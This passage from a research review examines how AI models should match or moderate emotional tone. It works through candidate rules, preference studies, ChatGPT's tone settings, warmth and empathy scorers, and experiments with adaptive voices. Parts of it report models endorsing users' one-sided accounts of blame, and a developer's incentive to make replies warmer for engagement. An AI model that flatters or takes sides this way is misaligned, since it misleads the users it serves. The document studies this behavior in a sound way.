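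It is also unclear how well models follow the tone rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3 Instant complied with the Model Spec on 84 percent of 596 test prompts, compared with 82 percent for GPT-5 Instant. But the prompts cover the whole document, averaging fewer than three per clause, and these overall scores don't separate tone from everything else.

### Five candidate rules

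Let u be the user's arousal and r the arousal of the reply, both on a scale from 0 (completely calm) to 10 (frantic). The table gives five rules, where n is the number of the reply. The last column shows each rule in the earlier two-speaker model, with the same invented values, a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, and a user who starts at 5.

| Rule | Reply arousal (r) | First reply | User after five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
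| Match the user | u | 5 | 8.1 |
| Match, then lower | 2 + (u − 2) × 0.5^(n − 1) | 5 | 3.9 |
| Hold steady | 2 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Stay slightly below | 0.8 × u | 4 | 5.5 |
| Let the user choose | The user's setting, here 4 | 4 | 5.3 |

Matching works best with good news. The future lawyer wants to share the excitement, and Chen and colleagues linked being emotionally in sync at such moments to happier marriages. When the user is distressed, matching risks a spiral like the one in the salary email example. Matching also carries the detector's mistakes into the reply. If the detector rates a mildly annoyed user 7 instead of 3, the assistant replies with the intensity of a 7.

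Matching the user's intensity and then lowering it should appeal to people who have been told to calm down. The first reply shows that the assistant understands how strongly the user feels, and later replies bring the intensity down. In the model, the user's arousal rises to 5.5 before it falls. However, a user who writes only once gets only the matching reply. The assistant could do both in one reply by following a heated first sentence with calm ones, but in an emergency the first sentence is the worst place for a heated tone.

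Holding steady is the safest rule for emergencies because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the user's arousal, which could be wrong, and it keeps the assistant from escalating along with the user. Its good result in the table is partly an artifact, though, because this version of the model leaves out the penalty for flat responses, such as a subdued "Congratulations" to the future lawyer.

Keeping the assistant's tone slightly below the user's intensity follows the counselors' habit of understating a feeling so that the client says more, but "slightly" may not be enough. In the model, the threshold for escalation was 75 percent of the user's intensity, so a user answered at 80 percent still becomes a little more agitated each turn. At 60 percent, the same user's intensity would fall to 3.7 in five turns.

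Letting users choose the assistant's tone means it doesn't have to guess their preference, which suits people who know what they like. But a setting chosen in a cheerful mood still applies when that mood changes. In the model, a constant reply level of 4 eventually brings any user to about 5.3, including one who started out calm.

None of these formulas includes the stakes. A developer could make the tone more urgent as the stakes rise, which would at least make it an honest signal. But a worried manner made the women in the mammogram experiment more anxious and forgetful. It seems better to let the stakes decide what the reply says first and how short it is, and to use them as a switch for the tone:

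- High stakes: r = 2.
- Low stakes and an unpleasant feeling: r = 0.6 × u.
- Low stakes and a pleasant feeling: r = u.

The numbers are placeholders, and the rule also needs an estimate of valence, meaning how positive or negative the user's emotion is. The main risk is misjudging the stakes, because an assistant that misses the danger will match whatever tone the user sets.

### Calm and agitated users at low and high stakes

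Suppose four people write to an assistant about a carbon monoxide alarm. The first is curious why it chirps once a minute. The second has the same problem, but hasn't slept and is typing in capitals. The third mentions that the alarm has been sounding since breakfast and everyone has a bit of a headache, and asks how to mute it. The fourth writes in a rush that the alarm is sounding and their daughter is dizzy and hard to wake.

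| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Calm user | "One chirp a minute usually means a low battery. If a new one doesn't stop it, check the date on the back, because old alarms chirp too." | "Get everyone outside now, and call emergency services from there. The alarm and the headaches could mean carbon monoxide poisoning. Don't mute it." |
| Agitated user | "A chirp every minute and no sleep is miserable. It's usually a low battery, so try a new one first." | "Get her outside now, and get everyone else out. Then call emergency services and tell them it may be carbon monoxide. Stay outside." |

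Almost any of the rules would produce the reply to the calm user who asked about the chirp, unless that user had chosen a livelier setting. The reply to the sleepless user comes from keeping the assistant's emotional intensity well below the user's. An assistant that matched the user exactly would also write in capitals, and one that strictly held steady might skip the sympathy and go straight to the battery.

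No rule based only on arousal is enough for the household with headaches. Matching and holding steady both give a suitably level tone, but an assistant could follow either rule perfectly and still explain where to find the mute button. The assistant has to base its first sentence on the stakes. For the parent, holding steady gives the right reply. An assistant that matched first and lowered the intensity later would sound as frightened as the parent in its most important message.

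The two high-stakes replies are nearly identical, although one user sounds casual and the other terrified. Both convey urgency through their instructions, and neither needs an exclamation mark.

### What people prefer

The best direct evidence on how emotional people want an assistant's replies to be comes from *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?* (Huang, Xu and Hong, 2026). The researchers showed 51 people twelve situations, including a dream job offer, insomnia and the death of a loved one. For each, participants chose among three prepared replies: non-emotional, moderately emotional or deeply emotional. The researchers tried to keep the length, facts and amount of advice similar so that people would judge the tone.

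The situation had a statistically significant overall effect on which replies people preferred, but no two situations differed reliably once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. People tended to prefer deeply emotional replies about a promotion or a new apartment and moderately emotional ones about regret over past mistakes. After a breakup, moderately emotional and non-emotional replies did relatively well. Men's and women's preferences did not differ reliably.

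Afterwards, moderate and deep replies received almost the same average rating, 7.98 and 7.96, compared with 4.96 for non-emotional replies. Ratings of deep replies varied much more, with a standard deviation of 2.18 against 1.32 for moderate ones, and some people found deep replies exaggerated or artificial. The moderate default that Huang and colleagues recommend therefore looks sensible.

People weren't very good at predicting what they would like. Before the task, 26 preferred moderate replies, 19 deep and six non-emotional. The reported changes imply that all six in the last group wanted more emotion after seeing the examples. Nine others moved from deep to moderate and eight from moderate to deep, so seeing the examples changed many individual preferences without making either style much more popular.

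The study can't show which tone would have helped, because participants only read about the situations and nobody measured whether a reply lowered distress. The twelve scenarios also varied what had happened to a person but not how agitated that person sounded. The deep replies included more perspective-taking, so they may have seemed more thoughtful as well as more emotional.

### What people do

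When people play the assistant's role, they seem to favor restraint. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral by Default?*, had 50 people listen to a voice agent in three invented situations, where it expressed anger about a betrayal, sadness about suffering children, or fear after finding a fresh corpse in the woods at night. Participants had 20 seconds to comfort or calm it, and software classified the emotion in their voices.

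The software most often labeled the 150 replies neutral, followed by calm or positive. People rarely answered anger with anger. Men's replies were mostly neutral, while women's varied more, with many labeled sad or happy. People matched and soothed sadness more than they did anger or fear.

Ma and colleagues conclude that a neutral first reply is a safe default, and that matching a sad user's tone and then turning gently positive can help. The evidence for that sequence is weak, because their emotion results record only the dominant feeling in each reply, not whether a speaker matched first and lifted the mood afterwards. The instructions to comfort or de-escalate also discouraged mirroring from the start. The distressed "user" was a recording, so the study couldn't test whether any of the replies worked.

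Written advice is even more restrained. In *Expecting Empathy*, Wang and Juan (2026) collected 28,239 Reddit posts about careers, business and personal finance, each with its top-ranked reply. They used word patterns to sort the posts by whether they asked for a decision, expressed distress or did both, such as a post from someone too frightened to sleep while choosing between two jobs. A language model then scored the empathy in each reply from 0 to 3 and estimated how much of the reply was practical.

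| Post | Average empathy | Replies scoring 0 | Practical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 0.24 | 77.6% | 88% |
| Decision and distress | 0.47 | 61.1% | 83% |
| Distress only | 0.48 | 60.9% | 77% |

People distressed about a decision got about as much empathy as people who were only distressed, and more practical help. But most got no empathy by this measure, and those who did usually got a brief acknowledgment. Wang and Juan separately counted offers of concrete help, such as describing what had worked for the writer, as "behavioral empathy." It was the most common kind, appearing in 37 percent of replies to stressed decision-makers.

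The scores give little reason to think that advice is better without empathy. Higher-scoring replies contained slightly less of it, but the correlation was tiny (−0.075) and reversed once the researchers accounted for length and other differences. Votes are also a doubtful measure of quality, since they come mostly from bystanders rather than the person who couldn't sleep.

Average empathy toward stressed decision-makers also varied by forum, from 0.57 in the career forum to 0.24 in the personal finance forum. An assistant trained to copy "what people do" would therefore learn the habits of whichever forum its developer picked. Developers also can't get a norm for emergencies from Reddit, because a person choosing between job offers has days to read the answers.

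These findings are compatible with Huang's. Her participants compared prepared replies to emotional events, while the Reddit users answered strangers who mostly wanted advice about work or money. A short acknowledgment followed by a practical answer would fit both sets of results reasonably well.

### ChatGPT's tone settings

On December 19, 2025, OpenAI gave users more control over ChatGPT's manner. *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that they could set its warmth, enthusiasm and use of emojis, headers and lists to "More," "Less" or "Default." These controls supplemented overall styles such as Professional, Candid and Quirky. In January 2026, users could still choose a base style and adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use in the Personalization menu.

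Separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm let someone who wants kind but calm replies choose more warmth and less enthusiasm. The announced controls don't include one for pace, though fewer headers and lists may make a reply feel less like a briefing.

The settings also don't distinguish between situations. A user who asks for more enthusiasm because they enjoy talking about recipes hasn't said how they want to discuss a biopsy. Huang and colleagues suggest starting with a default for the situation, then adjusting it based on the user's feedback and behavior, while keeping the controls visible. The assistant would then consider "More" when judging how enthusiastic to be, instead of treating it as a fixed level.

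OpenAI says these personalization controls in ChatGPT should never override a rule above the guideline level. In principle, a user who chooses more warmth should hear about the same flaws in their business plan, described more kindly.

### When preference and benefit differ

People don't always prefer the tone that does them the most good. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, warm listeners seemed helpful but left people more upset. Someone may also like a reply without noticing that it agrees with something harmful.

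OpenAI mostly defers to the user on tone. It says it wants to avoid being paternalistic, and that if someone asks for a roast, the assistant should generally provide one. Deferring to users is easier to defend on tone than on facts. Users are the best judges of whether a reply irritates them, and the evidence that any particular tone helps is too weak to justify overruling many of them.

The developer also has a financial interest in the assistant's tone. A warmer assistant may bring people back more often, which helps revenue whether or not it helps them. OpenAI has committed to optimizing replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time in the product that doesn't benefit the user, but outsiders would find it hard to tell from a friendly reply which aim shaped it.

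Some limits on tone apply whatever the user prefers. In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule at the highest level of authority that discourages language likely to increase isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Users can't override it, so ChatGPT shouldn't sound like the only one who understands a user, even if the user wants it to. OpenAI also has separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, with clearer boundaries. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can restrict tone further because their instructions outrank the user's. For example, a bank might reasonably forbid jokes about overdrafts.

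A sensible rule would let users choose the tone of a reply but not change its facts, its warnings or the order in which it gives urgent advice. If a user has asked for playful replies and then mentions that a carbon monoxide alarm is going off, the assistant should still begin with "Get everyone outside now" and save the playfulness until they are safe.

The right tone is less clear when a furious user tells the assistant to stop being so calm. The request deserves some weight, because calmness can be maddening. The assistant can drop the soothing phrases and speak more bluntly without insulting the person the user is angry at.

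Users could also decide in advance, while calm, how they want the assistant to treat them when they are upset. None of the controls announced in December 2025 offers that choice. The user would still be guessing about an unfamiliar situation, and the six people who had expected to prefer unemotional replies changed their minds within an hour or so. Users should therefore be able to change the setting while they are upset.

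## Measuring whether a reply fits

A rule such as "answer distress at 60 percent of the user's intensity" is useful only if a developer can check whether the assistant follows it. People can judge a few dozen replies, but comparing two versions of a model may require judging thousands. Most of the automatic scores that researchers use measure related qualities, such as warmth or empathy. These differ from fit because the same warm reply can suit one user and annoy another.

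### The gap between user and reply

The most direct measure follows from the definitions of overshoot and undershoot. Score the user's message and the reply for arousal, then subtract:

gap = reply arousal − user arousal

A positive gap is overshoot and a negative gap is undershoot. The same subtraction works for valence, where it detects a cheerful reply to bad news.

The developer also needs a target, because the best gap isn't always zero. Suppose a user's emotional intensity is 8 out of 10 about something unpleasant, and the stakes are low. Under the placeholder rule above, the reply should be at 0.6 × 8, or 4.8. A reply at 8 has a gap of zero but is 3.2 points too intense, while a reply at 5 has a gap of −3 and is almost exactly right. If the stakes are high, the target drops to 2, and the reply at 5 is also too intense.

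Errors in the two arousal scores also combine. If each score is typically off by 1.5 points and the errors are unrelated, the gap between the scores is typically off by about 2.1 points.

*Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scored therapy transcripts with Mohammad's word list, using ten-word windows that moved forward one word at a time, and a developer could use the same method. Word lists ignore context, however, so they often misjudge the replies that clinicians recommend. "You're really scared" scores as if the assistant were frightened, and "Don't panic" has the same problem. An LLM judge can do better if its rubric separates the feeling a reply names from the feeling it displays.

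### Emotional arcs over a session

A single gap describes one exchange, but tone also changes over a conversation. Researchers plot a speaker's valence or arousal from start to finish and call the line an emotional arc. Wang and colleagues compared the arcs of 58 real cognitive behavioral therapy sessions, taken from public video sites, with those of ten sets of 58 model-written dialogues about the same kinds of problem. Developers often use synthetic sessions as training data because real transcripts are private.

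A comparison of real and synthetic counseling sessions measured each speaker's average level of emotion, how much it varied, how long departures from the usual level lasted, and how fast emotion rose and returned to normal. Arousal varied far more in the real sessions (an effect size of 0.84, where 0 means no difference), though some of this may come from comparing transcribed speech with written text. Synthetic counselors sounded more positive than real ones and varied less. Synthetic clients returned to their usual valence faster than real clients, which may mean the models wrote clients who were easier to help.

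The excerpts are less clear-cut than the statistics. In a low-arousal moment, a synthetic counselor said, "Thanks for sharing that," and a real one said, "Okay. Let's keep going." Wang and colleagues prefer the real line because it keeps the client engaged, but a reader who didn't know which line was real might not prefer it.

They also lined up arcs from different sessions and correlated them:

| Average correlation | Two real sessions | Two synthetic sessions | One of each |
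|---|---|---|---|
| Clients' valence | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Clients' arousal | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Counselors' valence | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Counselors' arousal | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

Real sessions are no more similar to each other than they are to synthetic ones. A developer can't grade a conversation by how closely its emotional arc follows a real session's, because another real session would fail the same test. The synthetic dialogues were slightly more alike in valence, which suggests they were somewhat formulaic.

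These comparisons pair clients with clients and counselors with counselors, so they are weak evidence of whether a reply suited the person who received it. Correlating a counselor's arc with the client's in the same session would be a better measure of fit, but it would measure synchrony, which doesn't account for how intense the counselor's replies are.

### Warmth scores

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, introduced a widely discussed automatic score called SocioT Warmth. The idea behind it is that a warm text sounds like something a friend would say. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, estimates how probable the text is after several different openings, and the score compares the totals:

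warmth = log (P(warm) / P(cold))

P(warm) is the sum of the probabilities of "The friend said," "The lover said," "The mentor said" and "The idol said," each followed by the text. P(cold) is the same sum for a stranger, an enemy, an examiner and a dictator. If the warm total is 1.5 times the cold total, the score is about 0.41. Equal totals give 0, and a larger cold total gives a negative score.

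To test the score, Cheng and colleagues had four annotators label texts as warm or cold. The annotators agreed moderately with one another, and the texts they called warm had higher scores on average. High-scoring texts tended to contain "you" and positive words, while low-scoring ones had longer words and sentences.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, used a version of the score to check that their fine-tuned models had become warmer. They set aside 1,500 prompts, sampled equally from six types of request, and scored each model's replies before and during training. Averaging the score over many replies to the same prompts is fairly safe because oddities in single replies tend to cancel out.

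Single replies are another matter. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters, or roughly 50 words, so a kind opening can hide a curt ending. Length distorts it too. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, scored some short replies they had written themselves:

| Reply | SocioT Warmth |
|---|---|
| "Just OK." | 0.187 |
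| "OK." | 0.153 |
| "That sounds really tough." | 0.124 |
| The same, plus an apology and an offer to listen | 0.091 |

The most sympathetic reply got the lowest score. A newer language model might fix this, but a warmth score still wouldn't measure fit, because the formula contains nothing about the user. "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" gets the same score whether the user's dog has died or the user has asked for the time in Lisbon, so no cutoff can accept the reply in the first case and reject it in the second. A warmth score also keeps rising as replies get warmer, even after they become too warm for the situation.

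### Trained empathy scorers

A developer can train a scorer on people's ratings instead of imagining a friend's voice. Shi and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it, on about 45,000 texts that people had rated for empathy. The texts included conversations and short essays reacting to news stories, and the researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

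One version of the scorer assigns a probability to each of five levels, numbered 0 to 4, and uses these to compute a weighted average. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, the average level is 2.5, and dividing by 4 gives a score of 0.625. Another version predicts the score directly. A third also learns to rank a more empathetic rewrite of a reply above a less empathetic one.

The researchers tested whether the scores matched human judgment. They had GPT-4o write an empathetic reply and a colder one to each question, with similar length and practical content, and had a smaller model write a short neutral reply. People then rated individual replies from 1 to 5, and no one saw two replies to the same question. The researchers took each reply's median rating and checked how often each scorer ranked a pair of replies in the same order as people did.

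| Scorer | Empathetic vs. colder reply of similar length | Empathetic vs. short neutral reply | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Trained, with ranking | 58% | 98% | 78% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 57% | 99% | 78% |
| Trained, direct score | 58% | 97% | 78% |
| Trained, five levels | 61% | 91% | 76% |
| SocioT Warmth | 51% | 12% | 31% |

SocioT Warmth matched people's judgments in only 31 percent of comparisons. Guessing between two replies should do better, which suggests the score is systematically wrong rather than just noisy. Most of the errors came from short neutral replies, which it usually rated as warmer, as it did with "OK." Reversing its ratings on those pairs would match people's judgments nearly nine times in ten.

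Even so, the average score rose in all three model families that Shi and colleagues trained to be warmer. The score can apparently detect a general shift in style even though it is close to useless for choosing between two replies.

The other scorers did much better overall, mainly because half of the comparisons were easy. When the replies had similar length and content, none scored above 61 percent. Even a perfect scorer would have fallen short of 100 percent, because the human ordering was uncertain, with only three to five ratings per reply, and the researchers counted near-ties as disagreements. Still, these small differences between replies are the ones that matter to a developer adjusting tone.

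More empathy also isn't always a better fit. In one question, a user has packed all the kitchen utensils and has no fork for their takeout. The empathetic reply acknowledges the frustration, suggests chopsticks or a neighbor, and ends, "Don't be too hard on yourself." The short reply suggests chopsticks, a spoon or disposable utensils. A scorer gets credit for picking the reply people found more empathetic, though someone whose food is getting cold might prefer the short one.

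### Emotion matching and other benchmarks

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric to score fit directly. Its test, FACET, has 480 items in English and Chinese and includes a measure called emotion matching. This measure rewards replies whose tone and wording suit the user's emotion and situation, and penalizes simple mismatches.

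In their example, a user is disappointed that her boyfriend canceled an amusement park trip so he could see his friends. The failed reply tells her to take up a hobby and stay positive. The successful one compares the feeling to a balloon deflating. It is closer to her mood, but it also describes her plans as "swept aside with one sentence," which leans toward blaming the boyfriend. A judge using this rubric could reward a reply for taking the user's side, mistaking it for good tone matching.

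Gemini 2.5 Pro judged pairs of replies from nine models, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten times for every loss. The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy on questions about recognizing and reasoning about emotions.

| Model | Matching, English | Matching, Chinese | Accuracy, English |
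|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1090 | 1008 | 44% |
| GLM-4.5 | 1073 | 1065 | 44% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 1047 | 1283 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1045 | 1056 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1040 | 1021 | 57% |
| Kimi K2 | 1004 | 1051 | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 968 | 936 | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 816 | 1130 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 653 | 758 | 54% |

GPT-5 ranked second on the emotion questions in English but last at matching in both English and Chinese. Lv and colleagues attribute its poor matching to replies that often give a stock phrase of sympathy followed by a list of solutions. Qwen3-235B ranked second at matching in Chinese and eighth in English, so a developer can't assume that a tone tested in one language will work in another.

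Gemini was both judge and contestant, but it finished only fifth and sixth, so it doesn't seem to have favored itself much. A bigger limitation is that Elo ratings only show which of two replies a judge preferred, so a reply that fits poorly still wins if the other is worse. All nine models date from 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to current assistants.

Other benchmarks vary in how much they depend on tone. Lv and colleagues describe EQ-Bench 3, which tests models in multi-turn role-plays, such as a relationship conflict or a workplace mediation. EmoBench asks a model to choose the best solution to an emotional dilemma, so a model could score well even if it writes badly.

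CounselBench includes empathy ratings by five people for answers to 100 mental health questions. Shi and colleagues tested five prompts for using GPT-4o as a judge against those ratings, and the best reached a weighted kappa of 0.76. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily. Choosing the best of five prompts probably inflates the figure a little.

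### Nine behaviors in supportive replies

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed rubric. It replaces a single empathy score with nine behaviors, which the researchers developed with a clinical psychologist.

| Group | Behavior | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | Treats the user's feelings as understandable |
| | Regulatory containment | Steadies the user or lowers the pressure |
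| | Esteem support | Affirms the user's worth or ability |
| Reframe | Cognitive reappraisal | Offers another way to see the events |
| | Psychoeducation | Explains the reaction with general psychological knowledge |
| | Moral discordance | Disagrees with the user about blame |
| Endorse | Moral concordance | Agrees with the user about blame |
| | Appraisal endorsement | States the user's guess about motives or outcomes as fact |
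| | Emotional amplification | Raises the emotional intensity above the user's |

A judge scores each behavior in two steps. First, the judge decides whether the behavior is present and scores it 0 if it isn't. Otherwise, the judge rates its severity from 1 to 4, based on the strongest example in the reply. Separating the steps shows whether raters disagree about whether the behavior occurred or only about how severe it was. It also gives a count of how often each behavior occurs, which is helpful when some are rare.

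Chi and colleagues applied the rubric to GPT-5.6 Luna's replies to 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from forums for venting and half from forums for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as the writer's close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies, and 8,930 replies had usable scores from both.

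The three groups came from a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which measures tend to rise and fall together. Soothe and Reframe were moderately correlated (0.31), while Endorse had a slight negative correlation with Reframe (−0.10). Endorse had almost no correlation with Soothe (0.04), so how soothing a reply is barely predicts whether it endorses the user's story.

Each soothing behavior appeared in 80 to 93 percent of replies, and each reframing behavior in 68 to 85 percent. Endorsing behaviors were less common, at 19 to 40 percent. Emotional amplification was the rarest, at 18.6 percent. Posts from the venting forums got more soothing replies than posts from the advice forums, but also more endorsement.

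The table shows, in standard deviations, how asking the model to play a friend or a therapist changed the mix compared with its default replies.

| Persona | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both personas were modestly more soothing than the default, but the friend endorsed modestly more and the therapist modestly less. When the researchers adjusted for length, the difference in soothing disappeared. The difference in endorsement grew, so length doesn't explain it.

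The friend was 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist to state the user's interpretation as fact and 7 points more likely to agree about blame, but the two did not differ reliably in emotional amplification. The friend usually took the user's side in a measured tone, so a developer who monitored only emotional arousal would have missed the extra endorsement.

### Scoring three replies for amplification

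Suppose a user writes, "My sister forgot my birthday again. I'm a bit hurt. I don't think I matter much to her." The scores below come from applying the rubric to three invented replies.

| Reply | Emotional amplification | Appraisal endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| "It makes sense that you're a bit hurt, especially when it has happened before." | 0 | 0 |
| "Forgetting again is appalling, and you should be furious with her." | 3 | 0 |
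| "It's understandable to feel a bit hurt. She forgets because you aren't a priority for her." | 0 | 3 |

The second reply gets a 3 because it treats the event as an outrage before the user does. Replacing "hurt" with "heartbroken" would have scored a 2, and a 4 requires something like the assistant announcing its own disgust. The third reply is as calm as the first, but it states the user's fear about her sister as fact.

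Unlike a warmth score, an amplification score depends on what the user wrote. If the user had called her sister's behavior appalling and said she was furious, the second reply would no longer count as amplifying. The scale detects only overshoot, so a reply of "Which gift cards do you like?" would also get a 0. A developer could catch that undershoot by also checking the score for emotional validation. None of the nine behaviors covers the stakes.

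The bottom of the scale is confusing. A judge can give a score above 0 only after deciding that the reply raises the emotional intensity or prolongs the focus on the distress, yet level 1 describes a reply that matches the user's intensity or falls slightly below it. Taken literally, the rules give such a reply a 0, but a judge who looked at the levels first might give it a 1. If that happened often, the 18.6 percent figure is an overestimate.

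Amplification also seems hard to judge consistently. Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.3 and Qwen score about 9,000 replies with an earlier version of the rubric. Of the six behaviors for which they report agreement, amplification had the lowest kappa (0.52) and agreeing with the user's moral judgments had the highest (0.85).

### Experts, models and ordinary readers

To check the automatic scores, two annotators from a university counseling program independently scored 60 of the replies without knowing which persona had written them. The table gives weighted kappas.

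| Who is compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen and the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude and the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen and Claude | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary readers' average and the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The judges did well enough for comparing large groups of replies. Their figures for Endorse are higher than the experts' agreement with each other, but that doesn't make them better than the experts, because averaging two people's scores removes some of each person's quirks. Qwen and Claude agreed with each other much more than the experts did. They may be more consistent, or they may share blind spots.

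Chi and colleagues then recruited 94 American adults without clinical training. Each read one post with its three replies, scored the replies on the nine behaviors, which were described in simpler language, and rated how helpful and desirable the replies were. Individual readers agreed poorly about soothing and reframing, with reliabilities of 0.29 and 0.27, where 1 is perfect, and almost not at all about endorsement, at 0.08.

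By majority vote, readers detected 60 percent of the endorsing behaviors that both experts had marked as present. They agreed that endorsement was absent in 86 percent of the cases that both experts had marked as absent, so they mostly erred by missing endorsement. They detected 86 percent of soothing behaviors and 67 percent of reframing ones.

The 60 percent figure is 18 cases out of 30, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent. The experts' kappa of 0.40 is another reason for caution, because it means endorsement is partly a matter of opinion even among trained people. However, both experts agreed on those 30 cases, so they should have been the easier ones to spot.

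Readers' overall ratings didn't reveal the problem either. On a scale from 0 to 4, average helpfulness was 2.73 for the default replies, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Readers did notice some difference in style, since they identified the persona 48 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings could therefore increase endorsement without seeing any change in how helpful people find it.

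Endorsement can be appropriate. For example, a user whose landlord has illegally kept a deposit may deserve to hear that the landlord was wrong. The rubric describes only what a reply does, so someone still has to judge whether the facts justified the endorsement.

### Why scoring the reply isn't enough

Even a perfect score for a reply can't show how the user felt afterwards. Chi and colleagues didn't measure that, and their readers judged replies to other people's troubles. Nils and Rimé's warm listeners left people more upset, which scoring the listeners' words wouldn't have revealed.

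Comparing how a user feels before and after a reply is of limited use, because people also calm down on their own. In the two-speaker model, a user who starts at 5 and gets a half-strength reply is at 4.5 on the next turn, so the reply appears to have soothed them. But without the reply's influence, the user would have fallen to 3.5, so the reply slowed their recovery. To isolate a reply's effect, researchers have to assign different replies at random and compare how users feel afterwards, as some experiments with adaptive assistants have done.

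Evaluators also need to ask users directly whether a reply fit, if they can. Scoring the user's next message is a poor substitute, since models often misjudge emotional arousal in text and some users never write again. A person who closes the window after one reply may have got what they needed or given up, and the transcript is the same either way.

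## Experiments with assistants that adapt tone and pace

Experiments that randomly assign people different machine voices go back to at least 2005. Most measure whether people like the machine or perform better with it, and only a few measure whether people end up less upset.

### Matching a car's voice to the driver's mood

In *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State* (2005), Jonsson, Nass and colleagues recruited 40 adults through a temp agency and showed them about five minutes of film clips, either cheerful or sad and disturbing. They then drove in a PlayStation racing game while a recorded female voice called Chris made 36 remarks about the car and the road. Half the drivers in each mood heard Chris sound energetic and happy, and half heard her say the same words in a subdued, sad voice.

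Drivers whose mood matched the voice had fewer than half as many accidents on average. They also talked to Chris more and felt more alert, but they didn't respond reliably faster when a horn sounded. With ten people in each combination of mood and voice, the accident result is almost exactly at the usual threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.05).

The drivers who did worse had either a cheerful voice while upset or a gloomy one while happy, so the experiment is better evidence against mismatching valence than for mirroring agitation. The voice matched to upset drivers was quiet, and an assistant that always stayed low-key would have sounded much the same to them.

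Nass later told Hirshon, a science broadcaster, that sad drivers "felt better" with the sad voice. The paper reports how alert, careful, safe and confident the drivers felt, but not whether their mood had improved.

Chris didn't adapt either, because the researchers chose her manner before each drive. They expected a voice that followed every change of mood to be exhausting, and recommended balancing quick responses against some inertia.

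### A voice that followed the student's tone

Acosta and Ward (2010), in *Achieving Rapport with Turn-by-Turn, User-Responsive Emotional Coloring*, built a system that did adapt its emotional tone to the user. They started with recordings of a university coordinator telling ten students about graduate school. They had noticed that the coordinator was unusually pleasant to talk to. Annotators rated each remark for valence, activation (roughly arousal) and power (how dominant the speaker sounded).

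The coordinator served as a model of good rapport. In 962 pairs of remarks, her valence (how pleasant she sounded) tended to follow the student's, with a correlation of 0.34, while her power tended to move the opposite way (−0.31). Her activation (how worked up she sounded) had little to do with the student's (−0.14).

Acosta and Ward turned these patterns into rules for a talking program called Gracie:

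- reply valence = 0.52 × student valence + 1.22
- reply activation = 0.20 × student valence − 0.16 × student power + 6.03
- reply power = −0.29 × student power − 4.95

None of the rules used the student's activation. Gracie's values ran from about −30 to 30, and a student who sounded unhappy at −20 got a reply at about −9. In the two-speaker model, this corresponds to a g of about a half for valence and zero for arousal.

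One early version used rules with sudden jumps, so a small change in the student's voice could completely change Gracie's tone, and a tester called it "bi-polar." Another early version often spoke too fast to understand, presumably because the speech software expressed extreme joy by talking faster.

Thirty-six students each talked to three versions of Gracie in a balanced order. One followed the rules, and one had a flat tone. The third replayed the sequence of tones that Gracie had used with the previous student, so its tone varied just as much but didn't respond to the current student. This version let Acosta and Ward test whether students liked the responsiveness or just the variety. They also switched off speech recognition and wrote Gracie's remarks in advance to suit almost any answer.

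| | Responsive | Replayed | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt a connection (1–7) | 4.61 | 3.67 | 3.78 |
| Found it trustworthy (1–7) | 4.28 | 4.22 | 3.78 |
| Found it persuasive (1–7) | 4.17 | 3.67 | 2.97 |
| Students who liked it best | 20 | 9 | 7 |

Students felt reliably more connected to the responsive version than to either of the others, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The differences in trust were too small to be reliable. Both versions with a varied tone seemed more persuasive than the flat one, although the scripts were equivalent. Being more persuasive suited a program promoting graduate school, but a lively tone could also make an assistant's wrong answer more persuasive.

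Some students preferred the flat voice, possibly because it was always slow and clear. Of the nine who liked the replayed version best, eight had listed a language other than English first. Acosta and Ward noticed that non-native speakers often varied their voices less, so the responsive Gracie varied its voice less with them too. The students were not in distress, and nobody measured their mood.

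### Speech rate, pauses, sentence length and questions

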